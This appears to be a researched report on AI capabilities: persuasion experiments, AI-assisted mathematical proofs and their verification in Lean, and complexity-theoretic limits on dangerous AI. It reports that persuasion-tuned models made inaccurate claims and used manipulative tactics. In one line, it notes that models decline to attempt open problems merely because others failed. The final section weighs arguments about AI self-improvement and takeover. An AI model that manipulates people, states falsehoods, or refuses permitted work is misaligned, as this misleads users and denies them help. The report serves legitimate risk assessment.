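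Finding the most persuasive set of facts is NP-hard in the worst case, but this method only has to choose the best of a dozen replies. The predictor serves as a rough verifier that can score a reply instantly, though training it took tens of thousands of conversations with real people. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also made small models considerably more persuasive through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. They trained the models in environments built from records of people persuading one another.

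Someone with enough data on persuasion can therefore train a small model to match the persuasiveness of a much larger general model. A safety test limited to the models with the highest benchmark scores would miss the small model.

### The cost in accuracy

The same changes that made models more persuasive often made them less truthful. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would have a 15.9-point effect and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

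Making false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that tries to make 25 claims in a few minutes makes false ones because it runs out of reliable ones. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied.

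### What newer models add

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a separate team at Yale (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. They found that conversations with models raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted at most a minute, while the models typically wrote over 600 words, so the conversations also took up more of people's attention.

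Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least. Before the trial, Grok 4's developer, xAI, had reported that the model scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. High academic scores therefore don't guarantee a high rank in persuasion. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their experiments don't separate the effect of capability from the effects of training and style, which also differed between models.

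The earlier benefit of prompting models to use information also did not replicate across all the models. The prompt helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. A prompt that makes one model most persuasive can make another look much weaker, so testing with a single prompt isn't enough to rank models or show that one is safe.

Trials over time suggest that models' persuasiveness in short conversations has grown slowly, and much more slowly than their ability to do software work. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, and the models in the 2026 experiments averaged about 13. METR's time horizon for software tasks, by comparison, grew more than sixfold between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison between trials is rough, because they used different policy statements and the 2026 average includes older models.

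### Reasons to expect a low ceiling

One explanation for the slow growth is that listeners can only be persuaded so far. People have loyalties, prior opinions and little time for politics, and a better argument doesn't change that. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments, a median of ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

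A lasting effect of 1.9 points from one short conversation is still notable, and participants' wish to please the researchers does not easily explain it. But someone who wanted to keep opinions shifted would have to keep talking to people, and most of these participants talked only for pay. The difficulty of finding an audience may therefore limit a campaign more than the quality of its arguments does.

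People might also resist a chatbot if they know it is trying to persuade them, but the evidence conflicts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), based on a British experiment in July on policy issues, reports that disclosing this intent reduces persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants about the intent made no detectable difference to how much their conspiracy beliefs fell. People may react differently when a chatbot corrects a factual belief than when it promotes a policy, but neither experiment tested that directly.

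Competing messages are a stronger reason to expect small effects in politics, and these trials did not include them. Each participant heard one side of the argument from one persuader. In an election, both sides could use similar models, and much of their influence might cancel out. If only one side had a good model, or if the model's maker did not let it argue for the other side, the effect could be closer to what the trials found.

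### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

The opposing view is that short conversations with strangers reveal little about what a very capable model could do. *Artificial Influence* (2023) suggested that AI systems with personal relationships to their users could be far more persuasive than ordinary advertising. A friend who has listened to someone for months knows what they fear and whom they trust, and can wait for a good moment to ask for something.

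*What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an essay about the risks of superintelligent AI, argues that superhuman persuasion would require a system to predict how a person might react to many possible messages and to find a path to an unlikely outcome. It concludes that such a system would need general intelligence, so it couldn't be good at persuasion alone. If this is right, models' ability to persuade could improve slowly with size for years and then rise quickly once they predicted individuals well enough. The argument doesn't show that people are predictable enough for such persuasion to work.

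Models' present success doesn't seem to depend on such detailed predictions. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes this claim in its title (theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe and want). The small effect of personalisation is also consistent with this. But in the 2025 experiments, the models had only a participant's opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. The experiments tested whether a short profile helps in a conversation of about nine minutes, so they provide little evidence about months of contact.

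The most direct evidence on longer contact comes from a very small study, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Its 22 volunteers exchanged messages for a week with a person and with a language model, believing that both were human. At the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) agreed to the model's request and four (18%) to the person's. The comparison is limited because the two partners recommended different apps, the volunteers came from a university community and its contacts, and the human partners were trained staff rather than experienced fraudsters. The result justifies larger trials but is too weak to show how much a week of contact adds.

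Researchers have begun to study repeated conversations on a larger scale. *Talk2AI* (2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four rounds of persuasive conversations. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations with some participants, a questionnaire summary for others, and no personal information about the rest. This design can separate the effect of having personal information about someone from the effect of talking to them more often, though five days is a short time for a relationship to develop.

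Results may also vary with the setting. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The effects differed between public policy, finance and health, and between countries. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict whether it changed anyone's mind, so counting such tactics in transcripts can't replace a trial with people.

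Researchers can ask people to give away a £1 bonus or install a harmless app, but it would be unethical to try to persuade them to hand over their savings. The acts that matter most for the high-ceiling view are therefore the least likely to be tested in a controlled experiment, and evidence about them may have to come from investigations of real fraud.

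## The record of scientific and mathematical discoveries

Mathematical discoveries are easier to study than persuasion because each one comes with a proof that other people can check. Language models began to produce important ones in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These results are evidence of how far success on problems with known answers carries over to unsolved ones.

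### From known answers to open problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Professional mathematicians wrote the hardest group, Tier 4, to resemble small research projects. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of 43 problems (97.6%), according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Astra then solved the one remaining problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

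The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answer keys may have made the 2025 score too low, but they can't explain all of the rise. Even if 42% of Tier 4 was faulty and the best model of 2025 had solved every faulty problem correctly, its score would have been only 47%.

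Whoever writes a FrontierMath problem already knows the answer, so a solution of reasonable length must exist. An open problem comes with no such guarantee, since it may need methods that no one has invented, or the conjecture may be false. But like a FrontierMath problem, an open conjecture has a fixed statement, and experts can check a proposed proof of it, so it is much closer to a bounded problem than an election campaign is.

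### A counterexample that people had missed

The unit-distance problem is to place dots on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly an inch apart. With nine dots, a straight line gives eight such pairs and a three-by-three grid gives 12, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős showed that a finer grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better when there are many dots, and he conjectured that no arrangement could beat it.

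OpenAI asked an internal model, trained for general reasoning, whether Erdős was right. After hundreds of pages of argument and calculation, the model found a better arrangement by constructing a highly symmetrical lattice in a higher-dimensional space and projecting it onto a plane.

People chose the problem and cleaned up the proof. OpenAI asked several outside mathematicians to check the result, and they accepted it, although they saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning. One of them, Will Sawin, has since improved the arrangement. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal.

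The proof used existing tools. Most experts had believed Erdős's conjecture and put more effort into proving it than into looking for a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks the experts who checked the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time searching for one. She also recognised very similar ideas in earlier papers that the model hadn't credited. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model can pursue a long and unpromising approach to the end, but weaker evidence that it can invent new methods.

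### Hard reputations and cheap proofs

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and the conjecture says that nearly every graph has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice. The outlines of a cube's six faces do this, because every edge belongs to two faces.

ChatGPT's proof of a 50-year-old conjecture was surprisingly short and mostly combined methods people had already tried, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. OpenAI prompted the model to share the work among up to 64 parallel agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Mathematicians often find that models decline to attempt open problems because people have already failed at them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks a reputation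 for difficulty also discourages people. The number of years a problem has been open is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is.

In August 2026, OpenAI published proofs of ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each on a problem whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. An internal version of Astra found the proofs, and OpenAI said each cost less than $2,000. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

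At $2,000 per attempt, each proof cost about $20,000, counting failures, if one attempt in ten succeeded. The success rate could be lower. Epoch AI tried Astra on 68 open problems from Erdős's list, and Astra solved two within a fixed budget. At that rate, each solved problem would cost $68,000. The comparison is rough because the budgets and problems differed, and with only two successes the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 10%. Still, $68,000 is not much for a result that specialists had failed to find for ten years.

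One of the ten results extends work by the computer scientist Henry Yuen on games in which two players answer a referee's questions without talking to each other. If they can't be sure of winning one game, their chance of winning n games at once should shrink as n grows. Proving how fast it shrinks is much harder when the players share entangled quantum particles. Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance falls at least polynomially, and the new proof shows that it falls exponentially. At n = 100, for example, a chance of 1/n is 1%, while a chance of 0.9^n is about 0.003%.

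Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that GPT 5.5 had made little progress on the question when he tried the model on it a month earlier. He presumes the proof is correct because OpenAI published a version that a computer can check. But he can't say why anyone would have thought of the approach, or what else it might prove.

### Why a checker matters

Trial and error works only if someone can recognise a right answer. If each attempt at a proof has a 0.001 chance of being right, the chance of at least one success in 3,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. But on average only three of the 3,000 proofs will be right, and the other 2,997 may look just as convincing. A mathematician who spent a working day on each would need about 12 years. A quicker check helps only if it hardly ever accepts a wrong proof:

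| How often the check accepts a wrong proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 300 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 30 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.003 | 99.9% |

The table assumes the check accepts every correct proof. A referee who catches 99% of bad proofs is very good by human standards, but more than 90% of the proofs they accept would still be wrong.

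Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, comes close to the last row. Its kernel, a small part of the software, checks that every step of a proof follows from basic logical axioms. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

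A checker also helps while the model is still working. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each one right in one attempt out of ten. If it can test only the finished proof, each attempt at the whole proof has a 1 in 10^100 chance of success. If it can test each step before going on, it needs about ten attempts per step, or 1,000 in total. This assumes the model has already chosen the right steps, which may be the hardest part.

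The calculation for 3,000 attempts also depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If a problem needs an idea that the model will never produce, more attempts won't help. An average success rate over many problems doesn't show whether any of them are like this. Astra's two successes out of 68 could mean it had a 3% chance on each problem, or that it was certain to solve two of them and had no chance on the other 66.

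### Navier–Stokes and the value of a hint

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite at some point. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that such a breakdown can happen.

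OpenAI used an internal model that it described as significantly more capable than Astra. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at a cost of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. OpenAI began the effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems.

The human contribution to the proof is in dispute. The proof uses forcing, in which a smooth outside force drives the fluid towards breakdown. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed this approach. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in a personal capacity, had just used it on the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI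 had heard of his and Alpöge's progress and then taken up the same method. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author.

Bubeck denied both allegations and said OpenAI hadn't given its models the pair's prompts or proofs. However, the company couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of OpenAI's products had helped improve its models.

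A hint can help more than a lot of extra computing power. Suppose that only one of 1,000 plausible approaches works, and that an attempt using it succeeds one time in ten. Without a hint, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A rumour that correctly narrows the field to ten approaches raises this to one in 100. Even news that someone has solved a problem is a hint, because it suggests that existing methods are enough. If OpenAI did learn which approach looked promising, its result is weaker evidence that a model can choose a research direction, but it would still be strong evidence that a model can complete a difficult approach.

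OpenAI says that Lean has certified the proof. But according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in October that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem could still be true, because a valid Lean proof establishes a correctly stated theorem even if it uses a different argument. But if the two proofs differ, the Lean check doesn't verify the written one.

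In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, a breakdown without any outside force. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, describes their proof as readable but incomplete, so for now their result has less support than OpenAI's.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 and about 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann found a formula for estimating how many primes there are below any given number. His hypothesis, if true, limits how far such estimates can be wrong. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million. Formally, the hypothesis is that all the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, apart from some that mathematicians already understand, have a real part of exactly 1/2.

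Howlett, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis by August 2026 but had made significant progress on a related problem. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of new results, most of which came from a single prompt. One proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that AI had shown the zeros to be at most 3/8 away from where Riemann predicted, so their real parts must lie between 1/8 and 7/8.

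Experts have worked through that proof, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts. The number theorist Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it uses, calls it a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. His colleague Maksym Radziwiłł says that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this weaker version.

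Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. He started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, which settles an analogous question in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he and Claude replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

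Alpöge first worked on a simplified version of the problem, then steered Claude towards the right setting for the full one. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". His timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November, so the last stage took about six weeks. According to IBTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the announcement didn't specify which version of Claude he used, which makes the cost hard for outsiders to estimate.

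Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI couldn't have found the proof on its own, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided it for months. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that Alpöge's guidance was important on the route he and Claude took. Nobody has shown that a model working alone would have failed on every other route, and OpenAI's models got a good part of the way, to the quasi-Riemann result, with much less guidance.

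### How people checked 17 million lines

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. A machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take one person about 21 years of full-time work to read at ten minutes a page.

By the next day, Lean's users had checked the code. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

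1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis. Experts had already vetted this statement for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not an easier one. The checkers wrote a file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
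4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other programs accepted it, including two that come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

The third check guards against a valid proof of the wrong statement, which Lean would accept. For example, someone could change the definition of the zeta function deep inside the code, prove something trivial about the new function, and still call the result the Riemann Hypothesis.

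Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contains no hidden assumptions. His record also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions, but not every proposed generalisation, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

A few people still reject the proof. Jennifer Nielsen, who says she is a graduate student in physics, claimed on the day of the announcement to have found a serious flaw. Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that the experts' verdict hasn't changed. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but its rules would require this regardless of what the code contained. The institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed and the solution has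 won general acceptance.

Checking a proof can be much slower without such a tool, as one incomplete proof shows. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, and his 940-page draft became public on the same day as Alpöge's code. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, had been reading the draft for months and considered it credible. Within about eight hours of its release, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo said it wasn't ready to share.

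The Lean check doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal described the material as garbled. Mathematicians can now drop the assumption from the many theorems that assume the Riemann Hypothesis, but they will have to understand Claude's methods before they can use them on other problems.

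### Research without a quick check

Laboratory scientists have no equivalent of Lean. Their experiments are slow and can give false positives. Suppose 3,000 hypotheses about a disease include three that are true, the same proportion as before. If a test wrongly supports 5% of false hypotheses, about 150 of the 2,997 will pass along with the three true ones, so only 2% of the hypotheses that pass will be true. A second test with unrelated errors raises this share to 29%, and a third raises it to 89%. A second laboratory's result is therefore worth much more than a repeat by the first, which can produce the same errors again if its equipment is faulty.

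A biological discovery from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge a model's part. Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. Enzymes are molecules that speed up chemical reactions in living things. But a research group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

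An experiment can show whether the enzymes work as described, but not where the idea came from. If the Copenhagen group is right, Claude began with the results of years of human work. It may still have found something useful in them, but that is weak evidence that it could have made the discovery without the group. To test that, someone would have had to give Claude only the public literature and record its suggestions before giving it the group's findings.

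Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied a more controlled case in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, including writing the code and running the experiments. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the two resulting papers and rejected both. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well on the one paper it tried.

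Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge harshly when someone else answers their own question. But the pattern fits the mathematical results. A program can detect within minutes that an agent's code has crashed, but not that an experiment fails to answer the question or that a finding is too obvious to publish. Agents that receive plenty of feedback on their code and none on their judgement could easily produce work of this kind. The models that METR tested had similar trouble when it asked them to design new evaluations.

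Mathematics only partly overlaps with the problems whose answers people can check. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to look for weaknesses in cryptography with Claude Mythos Preview, and people can often test a claimed attack by running it. Some questions in mathematics have no way to check the answer, such as which conjectures are worth proving.

### Whether scores or experts saw it coming

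FrontierMath scores and the number of discoveries rose over the same period, so rising scores were a reason to expect better results on open problems, but they didn't show how much better. Astra solved nearly all the Tier 4 problems but only 3% of the 68 open Erdős problems. At its Tier 4 rate, it would have solved about 66 of them. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two sets of problems were selected differently. Test authors choose problems they can solve, while a list of open problems contains only those that nobody has yet solved.

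Models can make many discoveries even if they solve only a small share of the open problems they try, because they can try so many. At Astra's rate, a model that attempted 10,000 different open problems would solve about 300. A company can therefore use the average success rate to estimate how many problems it might solve, but not whether it will solve a particular one, such as the Riemann Hypothesis.

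Most forecasters expected the Riemann Hypothesis to last much longer. The newsletter thezvi and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* collect several predictions:

| Who | When | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site | July 2026 | A proof in the 2040s |
| Terence Tao | 35 days before the announcement | Perhaps 2050, with something beyond current AI |
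| Forecasters on Metaculus | One week before | A proof in 2035 |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | A 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year |
| Claude | Before the announcement | A 0.05% chance within 40 days |

The superforecasters' 10% wasn't necessarily a mistake, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Claude's 0.05% is much harder to defend, and Claude had also called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. When it later reviewed its errors, it said the biggest was failing to consider why someone would ask about such a short period, which might have meant that a proof already existed. The Metaculus dates may have been somewhat outdated, because many forecasters there don't update their predictions often.

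A few people did better. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet at even odds that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won $200. Aaronson recalls that the night before he heard the news, a dinner guest asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody could be sure of such things any more.

In March, Tao had explained the usual reason for expecting a long wait. Mathematicians value problems like the Riemann Hypothesis, he said, because a solution seems to require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing areas. The quasi-Riemann proof relies on unexpected connections, so a model can find them. People won't know whether the full proof also contains a new kind of mathematics until they understand it.

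The proof has also led to disagreement about what models will do next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything that people can test conclusively, including improving AI. Understanding AI says the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could settle the hardest conjectures and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are largely compatible, because Yudkowsky's claim doesn't cover tasks like wedding planning, where nobody can try thousands of plans and keep the best one. They differ over AI research, where a program can check some results, such as the speed of a training run, but can't judge whether a research question was worth asking.

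Forecasters may now be expecting too much. Within about a week of the announcement, a real-money prediction market raised the chance that someone will settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. According to thezvi, 5% was too low, but the jump was an overreaction. Solving one famous problem is evidence that models have become much better at mathematics, but it doesn't show that they can solve the next one.

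## Whether complexity theory can bound dangerous capabilities

When a model fails a test, the result applies only to that model with the tools available at the time. A theorem about computation would also apply to every future model, so some writers have looked to complexity theory for limits on what AI could ever do. The theory provides such limits only for narrowly defined tasks. Many of these limits also depend on unproved conjectures, and in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both claimed that their models had disproved one of the most widely used of these conjectures.

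### Two arguments for limits

Ramez Naam has argued that the difficulty of most real problems grows much faster than their size. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quotes his example of computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet chemists still find molecules hard to simulate.

Naam applied the same reasoning to an AI system that designs its own successor. Suppose a designer with an AI research ability of 1 can build a system with an ability of 2, and the work required grows with the square of the new system's ability. A designer with ability x can then build a system with ability 2√x. The generations after the first successor reach about 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and none passes 4. One of Naam's readers tried several such formulas in a spreadsheet, and progress levelled off under almost every assumption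 except that the work grows in proportion to ability.

Naam acknowledges that this leaves out new hardware. With ten times as many computers, the ceiling in the example rises from 4 to 40. If the work doubled with each extra unit of ability, the same increase in computers would raise the ceiling only to about 8.4. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much harder AI research gets as ability increases, which nobody has measured.

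A different argument relies on how unpredictable the world is. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from long-term strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. They expect AI to surpass people at much of the first kind of work, including hacking, but they expect much smaller gains in strategy. They argue that events involving many people are chaotic, so beyond some point in the future even the best forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule of thumb.

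They consider a contest between an AI system with long-term plans and people who use AI tools for short-term work. They imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and one run entirely by AI. They doubt that the second would have a large advantage, and they think a board would hesitate to follow a strategy that nobody could explain. People could accept a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without understanding it, but only if programs could check it, and no program can check a five-year business plan.

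Barak and Edelman support their view with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, but the company heads earned three times as much. General reasoning ability therefore can't be all that makes a leader valuable. It may still help, because company heads' scores rise with company size, starting at about 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest firms. All these scores also come from people, and a future AI system might differ from people far more than they differ from one another.

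Barak and Edelman state that their claims aren't mathematically proven. Even if they are right, their argument covers only harms that need a long-term strategy. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need to predict the world five years ahead, and Barak and Edelman agree that short-term systems could be dangerous.

### What hardness theorems leave out

Gwern reconstructs the argument from complexity as follows. Most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. This brings it slightly larger rewards, and the extra reward adds up to little in the long run.

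Gwern disputes nearly every step, starting with the first. A proof that a task is NP-hard concerns exact solutions to the worst cases. Training neural networks and playing Go are both hard in this sense, but computers do both very well. In the travelling salesman problem, which is also NP-hard, people have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. People can also often change a problem instead of solving it. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor.

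Gwern also points out that complexity classes ignore constant factors, such as faster chips and better-written code. These might let one agent handle problems two or ten times as large as another agent can. Whether they do depends on how fast the work grows:

| Work for a problem of size n | Largest size with 10^12 steps | Largest size with 10^15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1,000,000 | about 31,600,000 |
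| n³ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 2^n | 39 | 49 |

A thousand times more computing power makes the largest solvable problem ten times as large if the work grows as n³, but adds only about ten to its size if the work grows as 2^n. Naam's argument therefore holds for tasks that take exponential time in the cases that matter, because extra hardware helps very little with them.

A small advantage on each task can still matter a great deal. A side with a 55% chance of winning each round of a contest will win more than half of 101 rounds about 84% of the time. Gwern adds that such gains can compound, and that a capable system can run as many copies. Gwern also quotes Aaronson's observation that if P and NP are different, this limits human brains as well as computers. To defeat humanity, machines would only need better rules of thumb than people have, not an efficient way to solve every NP problem.

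Gwern claims that any one of these objections is enough to defeat the argument. That is true of the general argument, since its conclusion depends on every step. But a particular task could still be hard in typical cases, have no useful approximate solution and be impossible to avoid. None of the objections would help an attacker with such a task.

### How to check a claimed limit

To show that complexity puts a particular harm out of reach, someone would need to do the following:

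1. Name the harmful outcome, such as reading a private message, without assuming a method.
2. State a formal task, and show that nobody can bring about the outcome without solving it.
3. Fix the sizes that occur in practice.
4. Find out whether typical cases of those sizes are hard, and not only the worst ones.
5. Decide how good an answer the attacker needs.
6. Compare the work with the resources an attacker could have, including measurements and experiments as well as computing power.

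The second step is the easiest to overlook. Theorists usually start from a formal task and prove that it is hard, but the proof limits an attacker only if the attacker has to solve that task.

### Guessing a key

Many encryption systems scramble messages with a secret key of 128 random bits. There are 2^128 such keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tried 10^18 keys a second would need about 10^13 years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A million such computers would still need about 11 million years. On average, finding the right key would take half as long as trying them all.

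Guessing a random 128-bit encryption key is well suited to formal analysis. The key's length is fixed, so the analysis doesn't depend on what happens as n goes to infinity. Because the key is random, typical cases are about as hard as the worst one. An approximate answer is useless, because a key with one wrong bit decrypts the message to gibberish and gives no hint that the other 127 bits are right.

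But the harm comes from someone reading the message, which they can do without guessing the key. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency used, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The agency intercepted computers in the post to plant hardware in them, stole keys, and had weaknesses built into security software. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of the mathematics is often one of the least important influences on a system's security. An attacker might also persuade someone to reveal the message.

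Defenders can close some of these routes. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools could formally prove much more software secure. Attackers would then have fewer ways around the key, and the limit on guessing it would protect more of what people care about.

The calculation also assumes that guessing is the best way to find the key. A flaw in the encryption method could allow a much faster search, and nobody has proved that any method of protecting long messages with a short key is free of such flaws.

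### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Predicting the shape helps people design drugs and could also help someone design a toxin. In one standard model, the chain is a string of beads on a three-dimensional grid. Some beads avoid water, and the task is to find the arrangement in which as many of these as possible touch one another. This problem is NP-hard, and a chain of 100 beads has more than 10^60 possible arrangements.

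Naam used protein folding as an example of a problem that can be exponentially difficult. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments can. The theorem is still true, but it concerns the hardest possible amino-acid chains. Cells depend on proteins that fold quickly and reliably, so evolution has mostly kept easier ones. AlphaFold also learned from more than 100,000 shapes that scientists had already worked out, and its users rarely need every atom in exactly the right place.

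NP-hardness did not prevent AI from predicting protein shapes, because typical cases are easier than the worst cases and a close answer is good enough. But designing a useful or harmful protein also requires making the molecule and finding out what it does in a living body. If anything limits this capability, it is more likely to be the laboratory work than the calculation.

### Forecasting a chaotic system

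In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly. Suppose a forecaster starts with an error e, can tolerate an error E, and the error doubles every d days. The forecast stays useful for

d × log₂(E/e) days.

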